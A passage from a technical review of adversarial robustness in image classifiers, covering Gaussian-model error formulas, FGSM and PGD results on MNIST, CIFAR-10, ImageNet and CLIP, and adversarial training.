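Now suppose that every feature has the same mean, μ in the positive class and −μ in the negative class, and that w = w*, which is the most accurate choice when there is no attacker. Then ‖w‖₁ = dμ, w·w* = dμ² and ‖w‖₂ = √d·μ, and the formula reduces to

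error(ε) = Φ(√d(ε − μ)/σ)

When ε = μ, the error is 50% at any noise level, because the attacker can shift the mean of either class to the midpoint between the two class means.

### Low variance has no single effect

The table applies the short formula to three datasets with d = 100 features.

| Data | ε = 0 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (μ = 0.2, σ = 1) | 2.3% | 15.9% | 50% | 84.1% |
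| Less noise (μ = 0.2, σ = 0.5) | 0.003% | 2.3% | 50% | 97.7% |
| Smaller features (μ = 0.1, σ = 0.5) | 2.3% | 50% | 97.7% | over 99.9% |

Halving only the noise makes the error curve steeper around ε = μ, where the error added by each extra 0.01 of budget rises from about 4 to about 8 percentage points. The error at ε = 0.1 falls from 15.9% to 2.3%, but the error at ε = 0.3 rises from 84.1% to 97.7%. This happens because the margins cluster more tightly around 0.2, so fewer inputs have margins below 0.1 and more have margins below 0.3.

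Halving both the noise and the means halves the scale of the whole feature. The clean error stays at 2.3% because the classes overlap as much as before, but the same budget now has the same effect as a budget twice as large in the baseline.

The variance of each feature across the whole dataset is not enough to tell the last two datasets apart. This variance is σ² + μ², where σ² comes from the noise within each class and μ² from the separation between the classes. It is 0.29 for the data with less noise and 0.26 for the data with smaller features, but at ε = 0.1 their errors are 2.3% and 50%, respectively.

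Stating the budget in standard deviations, ε/σ, corrects for differences in scale but not in class separation. At ε/σ = 0.2, the error is 50% in both the baseline and the dataset with smaller features, which differ only in scale. The error is 2.3% in the dataset with less noise, because its classes are twice as far apart relative to the noise.

### When separation differs between features

Statisticians usually measure the difficulty of this kind of problem by the signal-to-noise ratio, the distance between the class means in units of the noise. When the noise is equal in all features, the ratio is 2‖w*‖₂/σ, and it determines the lowest possible clean error, Φ(−‖w*‖₂/σ). *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (Dan, Wei and Ravikumar, 2020) shows with a pair of distributions that this ratio does not measure difficulty under attack.

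Both distributions have σ = 1 and a signal-to-noise ratio of 12, so the best classifier for either makes about one mistake in a billion. In the first, every feature has a mean of 6/√d. In the second, one feature has a mean of 6 and the rest have a mean of zero. The attacker has an L-infinity budget of 6/√d, which is 0.06 if there are 10,000 features. In the first distribution, the attacker can erase the difference between the classes, so no classifier can do better than guessing. In the second, the attacker can only reduce the mean of the useful feature from 6 to 5.94, which raises the best classifier's error rate to about 1.4 in a billion.

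Dan and colleagues therefore define an adversarial signal-to-noise ratio, which is the distance between the class means after the attacker has moved them as close together as the budget allows. In general, finding it means solving a small optimisation problem. With an L-infinity budget and independent noise, each mean simply shrinks towards zero by ε and stops there, so that

adversarial ratio = 2√(Σᵢ (max(|μᵢ| − ε, 0)/σᵢ)²)

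where μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and noise of feature i. The lowest error that any classifier can achieve under attack, linear or not, is Φ of minus half this ratio. A feature with |μᵢ| below ε contributes nothing to the ratio, and the best classifier under attack ignores it, even if it helps on clean data.

Suppose 4 of 100 features have a mean of 0.8, the other 96 have a mean of 0.1, and σ = 1. One classifier weights every feature by its mean, which is the best choice on clean data, and another uses only the 4 strong features.

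| Classifier | ε = 0 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 features | 3.0% | 11.6% | 30.4% | 56.8% |
| Four strong features | 5.5% | 8.1% | 11.5% | 15.9% |

The weak features lower the clean error by 2.5 percentage points, but at ε = 0.3 they raise the error by more than 40. From ε = 0.1 upwards, the four-feature classifier is the best possible. The damage from a given ε depends on which features the classifier uses, and ordinary training favours those that improve clean accuracy.

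More training data do not correct this. Dan and colleagues simulated 50 features, one with a strong mean and 49 with a mean equal to the budget of 0.1. They compared an earlier method, which uses the estimated class mean as the weights, with their own, which first subtracts the part of the mean that an attacker could cancel. As the sample grew, the earlier method's error under attack levelled off above the best possible error, while theirs approached it. The remaining gap, calculated from the error formula, is about 4 percentage points (19.9% against 15.9%) when the strong feature has a mean of 1.1.

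Correlation between the noise in different features also changes the error curve, even if each feature's mean and variance stay the same. For noise with covariance matrix Σ, Dan and colleagues' version of the error formula replaces σ‖w‖₂ with √(wᵀΣw), the standard deviation of the score, so the variance that matters is the variance along the classifier's weights. If every pair of features in the baseline dataset had a noise correlation of 0.1, the errors at ε = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would be 27%, 38%, 50% and 62%, because the noise would no longer average out over the 100 features.

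### How much separation a robust classifier needs

In *Understanding and Quantifying Adversarial Examples Existence in Linear Classification*, Shi and Ding (2019) calculate how far apart two Gaussian classes must be for any linear classifier to be both accurate and robust. They measure separation by ‖w*‖₂/σ, half the ratio that Dan and colleagues use. Without an attacker, a value of 3 gives an error of about 0.1%, however many features there are.

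Under attack, the minimum separation depends on the budget. Shi and Ding reason that a perturbation is hard to notice if it is smaller than the noise already in the data, so they let ε grow with the typical size of that noise. The L2 norm of the noise is about σ√d, while its L-infinity norm, the size of its largest entry, grows only with √(log d). The table gives the resulting minimum separation, leaving out constant factors.

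| Norm of the budget | Size of the noise, in units of σ | Minimum separation | Minimum for d = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | d | √d | 100 |
| L2 | √d | √d | 100 |
| L4 | d^(1/4) | d^(1/4) | 10 |
| L-infinity | √(log d) | √(log d) | 3 |

Shi and Ding tested their L2 formulas on simulated data with 361 features, only one of which separated the classes. They trained a linear support vector machine, a standard classifier that separates classes by a wide gap, on 4,000 points and repeated the simulation 1,000 times for each setting. The measured error rates agreed closely with the formulas. At a separation of 2, the lowest possible error on clean inputs is 2.3%. When ε is 5.7, or 0.3 times the typical noise, even the best classifier fails on over 99.9% of inputs. Reducing its error to 2.3% again requires a separation of 7.7.

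Shi and Ding conclude from the last row of the table that robustness is easiest to achieve under an L-infinity budget. However, that threshold applies only in the best case, where all the separation lies in one feature. If the separation is spread evenly, every feature's mean must exceed ε, so the minimum separation for 10,000 features is about 100 times higher. The L-infinity budget in this calculation is also very large. The largest of 10,000 noise values is typically around 4σ, whereas a benchmark budget of 8/255 is only 0.125σ for a colour channel with σ = 0.25. The L2 thresholds are closer to practice, since changing every feature by 0.125σ gives an L2 norm 0.125 times that of typical noise, which is within the range that Shi and Ding simulated.

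*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* shows that, for any accurate linear classifier, the distance between the two class means limits the average L2 distance from an input to the decision boundary. This limit holds however the classifier was trained, and it requires the data to be bounded but not Gaussian.

When a linear classifier makes no mistakes, an input's distance to the boundary is y(w·x + b)/‖w‖₂. If the classes are equally common, averaging this distance over both classes cancels b and leaves w·(m₊ − m₋)/(2‖w‖₂), where m₊ and m₋ are the class means. This average is at most half the distance between the means. For an L-infinity budget, ‖w‖₁ replaces ‖w‖₂, and the average is at most half the largest gap between the class means in any single feature.

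The paper illustrates the limit with square images that contain a single line, vertical in one class and horizontal in the other. Every pixel is also brighter by a small amount a in the vertical class and darker by a in the horizontal class. A linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly by adding up the pixels, but it cannot use the direction of the line. The average L2 distance from an image to the classifier's boundary is a√d, half the distance between the class means. For 5 × 5 images with a = 0.02, that distance is 0.1, and an L-infinity budget just above 0.02 flips every image. The standard deviation of each pixel is 0.4, because the line passes through different pixels in different images. High feature variance therefore gives no protection when it does not separate the classes in a way the classifier can use.

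### Attacks that change the true class

In the two-class model, a budget above μ lets the attacker move the average positive input past the midpoint, to where negative inputs are more common. It is debatable whether the classifier is then wrong to change its answer, and Suggala and colleagues argue that it isn't. They count a perturbation as adversarial only if a reference classifier, such as a human viewer, gives the original and altered inputs the same label but the attacked classifier gives them different labels.

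Under Suggala and colleagues' definition, if the reference is the most accurate possible classifier, that classifier has no adversarial examples at any budget, because its answer changes only when the reference answer does. The error rates in the table of three datasets measure how easily an attacker can push an input across the best boundary, so none of the added error would count under this definition.

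Even under their definition, an accurate classifier can still be vulnerable. Suggala and colleagues constructed one that is nearly as accurate as possible but fails at a small budget. It gives the right weights to the few features that separate the classes, but it also gives a tiny weight, 1/√m in size, to each of m features that are pure noise. In their example with σ = 1, its clean error is 2.3%, compared with 1.4% for the best classifier.

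The attacker changes only the noise features. If m = 10,000, a budget of 0.097 shifts the score by 9.7, twice its average distance from zero, and the error rises from 2.3% to 97.7%. The reference label never changes, because the best classifier ignores these features. The budget needed for the attack is proportional to 1/√m, so adding noise features makes the classifier easier to attack.

A similar result holds for features with no variance, such as a pixel that is black in every training image. Gradient descent changes a weight only if the corresponding feature is sometimes nonzero, so the weight for that pixel keeps its random starting value. It has no effect on clean inputs, but an attacker who brightens the pixel can exploit it. Suggala and colleagues proved that training can therefore reach the best possible clean accuracy and still leave the classifier open to attacks of order 1/√m,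 where m is now the number of constant features. The proof assumes training without a penalty on large weights. Such a penalty would shrink the unused weights towards zero.

Shi and Ding address the same issue by limiting how far the attacker may move an input along the line between the class means, as well as the total perturbation. At a separation of 2, with ε = 5.7 and at most 0.6 of movement along that line, the best classifier's error is 8.1%, compared with over 99.9% when only the total perturbation is limited. But a classifier benefits only if its weights point almost exactly along that line. If they are 18 degrees off, its clean error is only 2.9%, but its error under the restricted attack is 66%.

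Shi and Ding brought the support vector machine close to the ideal by keeping its ten largest weights and setting the rest to zero. This worked because the classes differed in only one feature. When they spread the same difference evenly over all features, the method failed. Choosing a defence therefore required knowing which features separated the classes, as well as the size of the separation and the noise level.

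### Which directions to defend

Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024) study the choice of defence in *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*. Their inputs form a single Gaussian cloud centred on zero, and a fixed linear rule, called the teacher, divides the cloud into two classes. The features come in blocks, each with its own variance. The attacker's budget is an ellipsoid, which becomes an ordinary L2 budget if the attacker treats all directions alike. The formulas are exact in the limit where the number of features d and the number of training examples n both grow in a fixed ratio, and they matched simulations with 1,000 features well.

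In this model, variance and separation cannot change independently. The teacher's boundary runs through the middle of the cloud, so shrinking every feature brings every input closer to it, as in the dataset with smaller features. If all features have standard deviation σ, the labels contain no noise, and the classifier has learned the teacher's rule perfectly, then the error under an L2 budget of ε is the share of inputs within ε of the boundary. This share is 2Φ(ε/σ) − 1, which is 8.0% at ε/σ = 0.1 and 15.9% at ε/σ = 0.2. The curve is steepest at ε = 0 because the data are densest at the boundary, whereas the curve for two separate classes is steepest at ε = μ.

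Tanner and colleagues split the error under attack into the clean error and the boundary error, the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that the attacker can make it get wrong. They call a feature useful if it predicts the label, and robust if it still does so after the worst attack. In their simulations, the clean error with plentiful data depended mainly on usefulness, and the boundary error depended mainly on robustness.

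They then examined adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked inputs. If all features are of the same type, adversarial training stops making a difference once the examples far outnumber the features. Its effect shrinks at least as fast as d/n, the ratio of features to examples. If the features are of different types, the choice of which ones to defend matters however much data there is.

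In one experiment, two blocks were equally useful but one was less robust. Training that gave more protection to the less robust block lowered the boundary error but raised the clean error, so the total error could rise or fall. Tanner and colleagues derived a condition under which the total falls, and it always holds when the attacker's budget is small enough.

They recommend protecting the non-robust features and find that a uniform defence, which trains against perturbations of equal size in every direction, already does this well. A perturbation of fixed size is larger relative to the spread of a low-variance feature, so uniform training discourages reliance on those features most. On CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, they find that both the uniform defence and one that protects each direction in inverse proportion to its variance are effective. One way to test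 the underlying idea on real images is to attack along principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the data varies along them.

Whether a defence reduces accuracy depends on how the attacked directions relate to the teacher's rule. When the attack concentrates on directions that are irrelevant to the label, strong enough adversarial training removes the boundary error entirely without reducing accuracy. When it concentrates on directions that determine the label, robustness trades off against accuracy, and a single training budget gives the lowest total error. A model can therefore ignore the useless noise features in Suggala and colleagues' construction without losing accuracy, whereas ignoring weak but informative features makes it less accurate.

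### What Gaussian and linear models leave out

Gaussian classes always overlap, so every increase in ε adds some error. Real classes may have a gap between them. Suggala and colleagues simulated such a case with inputs spread evenly over two squares whose nearest edges are 2 units apart. In each square, 70% of the labels belong to the majority class, so no classifier can have a clean error below 30%. If a classifier's boundary lies halfway between the squares, an L-infinity attack adds no error until ε reaches 1. At ε = 1.5, the attack can push a quarter of the inputs across the boundary, which raises the error to 47.5%. Suggala and colleagues proved that, with a gap this wide, adversarial training at budgets up to 1 need not reduce clean accuracy.

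It was unclear at the time whether image datasets have such a gap at the budgets researchers use. Suggala and colleagues cite a study with human viewers that suggested CIFAR-10 has no such gap at an L-infinity budget of 0.1. That budget is about three times the usual 8/255, so the study does not establish whether CIFAR-10 has a gap at 8/255.

Unlike pixels, Gaussian features also have no upper or lower limit, so clipping never reduces the attacker's change. On MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or white, a pixel's mean and variance describe its distribution poorly, and the formulas overstate how far an attack can move the pixel.

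If the model is linear, FGSM finds the worst-case perturbation. In a network, FGSM can fall short of the worst case, and changing the data's variance can alter the size of that gap as well as the margins. The network's weights also depend on the data, so retraining on rescaled or less noisy inputs can produce a classifier that relies on different features.

The class means do not limit a nonlinear classifier in the way they limit a linear one. In the line-image example, a classifier that multiplies pairs of pixels can detect the line's direction. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* found that, on 2 × 2 images, the smallest perturbation that fooled such a classifier visibly changed the line's direction, while a barely visible change fooled the linear one. For these quadratic classifiers, the limit on robustness depends on the distance between the classes' second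 moments, which are the average products of pairs of features. The paper reports that this distance is much larger than the distance between the class means for many datasets of interest. A small gap between class means is therefore a reliable sign that a linear model is vulnerable, but not that a network is, because a network may separate the classes by patterns that the means do not capture.

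## Experiments on standard image classifiers

Undefended networks with standard training lose much of their accuracy at budgets of a few grey levels out of 255, and some recent ones lose nearly all of it at a single level. The effect of increasing the budget further depends on the attack. On ImageNet, the damage from FGSM levelled off over a wide range of ε, while an iterative attack aimed at a chosen wrong class fooled the network on almost every image as ε grew.

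### MNIST and CIFAR-10

Goodfellow and colleagues tried one budget on each dataset. On MNIST they ran FGSM at ε = 0.25 against several kinds of classifier:

| Classifier | Error under FGSM | Average confidence in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Generative model | 97.5% | – |
| Twelve maxout networks, averaged | 91.1% | – |
| One maxout network | 89.4% | 97.6% |
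| Shallow RBF network | 55.4% | 1.2% |

The softmax classifier has no hidden layers. A maxout network has hidden units that each output the largest of several weighted sums, and it misclassifies only about 1% of clean digits. An RBF network gives a class a high score only when the input lies close to a stored template. It misclassified more than half of the attacked digits, but with almost no confidence. Averaging twelve networks gave little protection, with 87.9% error even when the attack targeted only one of them.

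On CIFAR-10, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15% of images at ε = 0.1, which is about 0.2 standard deviations of its inputs. The MNIST budget was about 0.8 standard deviations, since MNIST pixels have a standard deviation of about 0.31. The two maxout networks therefore failed about equally often, even though the MNIST budget was about four times as large in standard deviations. CIFAR-10 images have four times as many features, and their classes are harder to separate. Either could explain why a smaller budget was enough on CIFAR-10.

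Testing one budget per dataset doesn't show how attack strength changes with the budget. However, Goodfellow and colleagues plotted a maxout network's scores for one handwritten 4 as ε varied. The wrong answers held over a wide range of ε and became more extreme as the perturbation grew, with no sign of overshoot.

Mollard, Becker and Röhrbein (2026), in *Adversarial Evasion Attacks on Computer Vision using SHAP Values*, reported a much lower error rate on MNIST. They attacked a small convolutional network with 99% clean accuracy, using ε = 0.2 and a version of FGSM that they credit to Kurakin and colleagues and describe as iterative. The network misclassified only 34% of the digits. On some images in their tests, the attack raised the network's confidence in the correct class. They attribute this to gradients that had become uninformative, so the 34% probably reflects a weak attack more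 than the highest error that a budget of 0.2 can cause.

### One step against many on ImageNet

Kurakin and colleagues ran a much wider sweep on ImageNet, whose photographs fall into 1,000 classes. They attacked Inception v3, a convolutional network, on all 50,000 validation images, at budgets from 2 to 128 on the 0–255 scale. They measured how often the network's first choice was correct (top-1 accuracy) and how often the correct class was among its first five choices (top-5 accuracy).

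At the smallest budget, FGSM halved top-1 accuracy and cut top-5 accuracy by about 40%. Top-1 accuracy then stayed roughly level up to ε = 32 and fell slowly to almost zero at ε = 128. At that budget, the noise also hides the image's content from people, so the final drop in accuracy is poor evidence of a fault in the network.

A second paper by the same team allows a closer comparison of attacks. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, put FGSM's top-1 error at 63% to 69% for budgets from 2 to 32, so a sixteenfold increase in ε changed the error by six points at most. They also tested attacks that pull the image towards the class the network considers least likely, written y_LL:

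x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y_LL))

The minus sign lowers the loss for that class instead of raising the loss for the true class. The iterative version repeats this with the same step size and step counts as BIM. The table shows top-1 accuracy for undefended Inception v3 networks.

| ε (of 255) | FGSM (true class, one step) | True class, many steps | Least likely class, one step | Least likely class, many steps |
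|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.8% | 78.3% | 78.4% | 78.3% |
| 2 | 40.7% | 31.4% | 30.8% | 23.3% |
| 4 | 39.0% | 28.1% | 27.2% | 5.5% |
| 8 | 37.9% | 26.4% | 27.2% | 1.8% |
| 16 | 36.7% | 25.9% | 29.5% | 0.7% |

The FGSM figures come from a network trained for fewer steps, so they are not exactly comparable with the rest. Even so, neither taking many attack steps nor targeting a wrong class was enough alone to bring accuracy close to zero. At ε = 16, accuracy was 25.9% after many steps away from the true class, 29.5% after one step towards the least likely class, and 0.7% after many steps towards the least likely class.

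In the one-step attack, a larger ε only moves the image further along the same straight line, where it can overshoot. Accuracy on 50,000 attacked images rose from 27.2% at ε = 8 to 29.5% at ε = 16. For a deeper version of the network, it rose from 30.0% to 31.6%.

The iterative version adjusts its direction after every step, so it can use a larger budget. Because the probabilities of all classes add up to one, raising the target's probability lowers the combined probability of the others. Once the target's probability exceeds one half, the true class can no longer rank first.

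The many-step attack on the true class also adjusts its direction at each step, so its plateau needs another explanation. At ε = 16, it reduced top-1 accuracy to 25.9% and top-5 accuracy to 28.8%. When the network's first choice was wrong, the right class had nearly always dropped out of the top five too. The attack failed altogether on the remaining quarter of images.

One possible cause is the size of the gradient. The gradient of the true-class loss shrinks towards zero as the probability of the true class approaches one, and rounding errors may then determine many of its signs. The gradient towards the least likely class is large in those cases. However, Inception v3's training normally includes label smoothing, which discourages probabilities close to one, and this weakens the explanation.

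A more recent test suggests that attacks on undefended networks can fool more than a quarter of the images. *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* (2026) reports that the accuracy of a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, fell from 81.48% to 17.09% under FGSM and to 2.00% under ten steps of PGD. The paper calls the perturbations minimal, but its ε of 0.1 on the 0–1 scale is about 25 grey levels, three times the usual 8.

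The gap between single-step and multi-step attacks also appears in vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) compared FGSM perturbations with seven-step PGD perturbations while fine-tuning these networks on attacked images. As ε grew, the two pointed in increasingly different directions, and FGSM became weaker relative to PGD.

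### Transfer and printed photographs

A larger budget can make adversarial images work more often on other networks, even when it adds few mistakes on the network under attack. Kurakin and colleagues made adversarial images for one copy of Inception v3 and tested them on another copy trained from different random initial weights. When ε went from 8 to 16, the number of images that the first copy misclassified rose by less than 1%, while the number that both copies misclassified rose by more than 20%.

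The attacks that were most effective against the original network transferred least often. At ε = 16, 56% to 58% of successful FGSM images also fooled the other copy, compared with 41% to 46% for the many-step attack on the true class and 13% to 15% for the many-step attack towards the least likely class. The paper suggests that many-step attacks overfit to the parameters of a particular network.

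The pattern is similar when images are printed and photographed. In their earlier paper, Kurakin and colleagues printed clean and attacked images on an office printer and photographed the pages with a phone. They held the phone by hand in ordinary indoor light, so that the photos would vary in small ways that might destroy a delicate perturbation. Software straightened and cropped the photos using QR codes in the corners of each page. They tested each attack and budget on 102 randomly chosen images. The table gives top-1 accuracy on the attacked images.

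| ε (of 255) | FGSM, image file | FGSM, photograph | Least likely class (many steps), image file | Least likely class (many steps), photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35.3% | 54.5% | 20.6% | 68.6% |
| 4 | 33.3% | 52.9% | 9.8% | 75.8% |
| 8 | 30.4% | 49.0% | 0.0% | 69.6% |
| 16 | 36.3% | 36.4% | 1.0% | 60.0% |

FGSM did about as much damage at ε = 2 as at ε = 16 when the network classified the image files directly, but the larger budget did clearly more damage when it classified photographs of the adversarial images. At ε = 16, the least-likely-class attack fooled the network on almost all the files, but the network classified 60% of the photographs correctly, not far below its 71% on photographs of the clean images.

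With only 102 images, each figure is uncertain by up to about ten percentage points, and each row uses a different sample. The destruction rate, as Kurakin and colleagues call it, is a better measure. It is the share of images misclassified only after the attack that the network classifies correctly again once they are printed and photographed. For FGSM, the rate fell from 61.1% at ε = 2 to 46.7%, 33.3% and finally 12.5% at ε = 16. For the least-likely-class attack, it stayed between 72% and 90%.

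Because an attacker can choose which images to print, Kurakin and colleagues repeated the experiment using only images on which the attack had already worked and the network was at least 80% confident of its answer. FGSM at ε = 16 then fooled the network on about 95% of the photographs. Selection did not help the iterative attacks, and for the many-step attack on the true class at ε = 16, the destruction rate rose from 40.4% on random images to 60.0% on selected ones. The team's explanation is that these attacks reach high confidence through fine adjustments between pixels, which the printer and camera wipe out.

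In tests on 1,000 images at ε = 16, changes in brightness and contrast undid fewer than 5% of adversarial images from FGSM and from the iterative attack on the true class. Blur, added noise and JPEG compression undid far more of the images from the iterative attacks, reaching 80% to 90% in some settings.

### How visible the changes are

A larger budget makes an attack easier to see. Asghar, Zhang and Kaafar (2025), in *Property-Preserving Hashing for ℓ1-Distance Predicates*, measured the distortion on 1,000 photographs from Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They used LPIPS, a score that approximates human judgement by comparing two images through the features of a neural network. They say two images generally look alike when the score is below 0.2 and clearly different when it is above 0.3.

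The reported ε values need converting to the 0–1 scale. The average change reported for FGSM implies that ε = 0.1 moved each colour value by about 5.8 levels out of 255, whereas 0.1 on the 0–1 scale would be 25.5 levels. A change of 5.8 levels is almost exactly 0.1 standard deviations for typical ImageNet colour channels, so the attack probably ran on standardised inputs.

| Stated ε | Approximate budget in levels (of 255) | LPIPS under FGSM | LPIPS under PGD |
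|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.3 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| 0.02 | 1.2 | 0.052 | 0.015 |
| 0.05 | 2.9 | 0.245 | 0.047 |
| 0.1 | 5.8 | 0.560 | 0.119 |
| 0.2 | 11.6 | 0.991 | 0.287 |
| 0.3 | 17.3 | 1.211 | 0.449 |

PGD distorts the image much less than FGSM at the same budget because it doesn't use the whole budget. At the largest budget, it changed colour values by only about 4 levels on average, out of a possible 17. Kurakin and colleagues also noticed that their iterative attacks made finer changes than FGSM and did not always reach the limit of the budget.

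The cut-offs are less reliable than the trend. By the LPIPS scores, FGSM perturbations are already conspicuous at about 6 levels, but Kurakin and colleagues considered 16 levels acceptable.

Mollard and colleagues chose ε by eye for each dataset so that the changes were barely noticeable. For small portraits of animals and of people, they used 0.2, or 51 levels, and the attack caused misclassification rates of 52% and 69%, respectively. For larger pictures of cats and dogs, they used 0.01, and the rate was 98%.

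So a budget twenty times smaller did far more damage. The cat and dog pictures have about six times as many features as the portraits, which by the √d rule would account for a factor of about 2.5 in the budget. The rest of the difference could come from the network, which was hundreds of times larger, from the images, or from attacks that worked poorly on the small networks. Equally visible perturbations can do different amounts of damage, and the three authors evidently count larger changes as barely noticeable than Kurakin and colleagues do.

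### Image-text models and vision transformers

Recent image-text models are at least as fragile as the older classifiers. OpenAI's CLIP, released in 2021, was trained on pairs of images and captions. It classifies an image by comparing it with a short text description of each class, so it needs no training on the dataset being classified. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) attacked two versions of CLIP, both with vision transformers as image encoders, using ten steps of PGD at 1/255.

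| Datasets | CLIP-B/32, clean | CLIP-B/32, attacked | CLIP-L/14, clean | CLIP-L/14, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General objects | 76.7% | 4.0% | 83.7% | 4.0% |
| Fine-grained classes | 71.8% | 0.3% | 84.2% | 0.3% |
| Scenes | 38.8% | 0.4% | 45.3% | 0.2% |
| Specialised domains | 35.9% | 6.6% | 46.8% | 0.3% |

The larger model, CLIP-L/14, was more accurate on clean images but no more robust. A budget of 1/255 is also the 8-bit precision limit that Goodfellow and colleagues used to argue for a budget.

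*Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) tested CLIP on 14 datasets at ε = 2/255 with AutoAttack, a standard set of several strong attacks, and accuracy on each dataset was between 0.00% and 0.08%. Against attacks this strong, CLIP loses most of its accuracy below 1/255, and raising ε from 2/255 to 16/255 could not visibly reduce it further. Accuracy under FGSM on ImageNet also levelled off, but about a third of the images were still classified correctly, and a better attack could have caused errors on them.

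Testing several budgets shows more of the curve of accuracy against ε when the model has some protection. *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* (2025) tested image compression as a defence for a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer against FGSM, its iterative version and PGD. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, accuracy with the defence fell further as ε grew under all three attacks. In *Defense That Attacks* (2025), the accuracy of a vision transformer trained on attacked images also fell, from 68% to 8% over five rising budgets. In *DRIFT* (2025), a vision transformer with a different defence went from 76% at 2/255 to 59% at 20/255 under a PGD attack that did not account for the defence.

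### Budgets below one grey level

Ma tested perturbation budgets below 1/255 on undefended convolutional networks that model gold prices. The networks take greyscale images of the previous 15 trading days. One image is a chart of prices and trading volume, and the other is a grid of 15 technical indicators. The test included only days on which the price moved by at least 0.6%.

Ma reports the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when every prediction is right, 0 at the level of chance and −1 when every prediction is wrong. These are the results under PGD:

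| Network and picture | No attack | ε = 0.25/255 | ε = 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, price chart | 0.109 | 0.054 | −0.088 |
| Small network, indicators | 0.079 | 0.024 | −0.186 |
| ResNet-18, price chart | 0.019 | −0.443 | −0.952 |
| ResNet-18, indicators | 0.082 | −0.999 | −1.000 |

Performance fell further as the budget grew in every row, and in all of Ma's PGD comparisons the drop was largest at 1/255, the largest of the four budgets. The ResNet-18 that reads indicators had already lost almost all its performance at 0.25/255, a quarter of a grey level.

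The experiment has two limitations. The networks were barely better than chance before the attack, so many inputs probably had very small margins. Also, saving the picture as an ordinary 8-bit file would erase a change of a quarter of a level, because the value would round back to the original. Ma presents the attack as a stress test of the image representation and does not claim that a real trader could carry it out.

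Ma also gave the small network both pictures at once, stacked as two channels, and let the attacker alter one or both. At a budget of 1/255, attacking only the price chart lowered the coefficient by 0.193, and attacking only the indicators lowered it by 0.183. Attacking both lowered it by 0.406, slightly more than the sum of the separate drops. This is similar to the linear model, where shifts in the score from separate features add up, although the coefficient need not change in proportion to the score.

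## Experiments on image classifiers trained to resist attack

A network trained on attacked images keeps much more of its accuracy under attack than an undefended one. The protection is strongest at budgets up to the one used in training. Just beyond that budget, accuracy drops sharply on MNIST and declines gradually on CIFAR-10. Training at a larger budget extends the protection, but on most datasets it also reduces accuracy on clean images.

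### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training images small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the average loss small after an attack. Mądry and colleagues wrote this goal as

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where E is the average over images x and their labels y. The inner maximum is the worst-case loss W(ε), so the budget is part of what the network learns to do. Training at a different ε is a different problem, and it usually leads to different weights.

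In each training step, the training program first runs PGD on a batch of images, within ε and with the current weights. It then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the attacked images, and adjusts the weights to lower that loss. Danskin's theorem implies that this adjustment also lowers the worst-case loss if PGD has found the true maximum and the loss is smooth. Neither condition holds exactly for a ReLU network, but the loss on attacked images fell steadily in Mądry and colleagues' training runs.

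The method works only if PGD comes close to the worst case. To check this, the team took five images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and started PGD from 100,000 random points around each. The end points lay far apart, but their losses were nearly equal, with no outliers. A much more damaging perturbation could still exist within the budget, but a gradient-based attack would be unlikely to find it.

### Curves for networks trained at one budget

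Mądry and colleagues trained one network on MNIST at ε = 0.3 and another on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The table gives each network's accuracy when the test budget equals the training budget.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD (40 steps on MNIST, 7 on CIFAR-10) | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| Strongest PGD (100 steps and 20 restarts on MNIST, 20 steps on CIFAR-10) | 89.3% | 45.8% |

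An undefended copy of the MNIST network had 6.4% accuracy under FGSM. The choice of attack still matters after adversarial training, since the CIFAR-10 network appears ten percentage points more robust under FGSM than under PGD.

The team then kept the weights fixed and varied the test budget. Accuracy at every smaller budget was at least as high as at the training budget. An ideal accuracy-budget curve always behaves this way, so this result mainly suggests that PGD was searching well. The sharp drop in MNIST accuracy soon after 0.3 is more informative.

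In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020) report how accuracy fell as the perturbation budget ε grew. Under 200 steps of PGD, an MNIST network trained at ε = 0.3 fell from 91% accuracy at ε = 0.3 to 15% at ε = 0.4. The accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network trained at ε = 8/255 declined more gradually, from 87% on clean images to 53% at 8/255, 18% at 16/255 and 1% at 32/255.

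The difference probably arises because most MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1. With a budget of 0.3, the attacker can raise a black pixel to at most 0.3 and lower a white one to at least 0.7, so any threshold between those values still separates ink from background. Training at 0.3 therefore doesn't require the network's threshold to be exactly 0.5. If the threshold is 0.35, a budget of 0.4 is enough to make the network treat any black pixel as white.

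Shaeiri and colleagues studied two classes of images whose pixels take only two values. They proved that an attack causes the best classifier no extra errors until the budget reaches half the gap between those values, when accuracy falls to chance. CIFAR-10 pixels also take the values in between, so thresholding them cannot undo the attack, and accuracy falls gradually as the budget grows.

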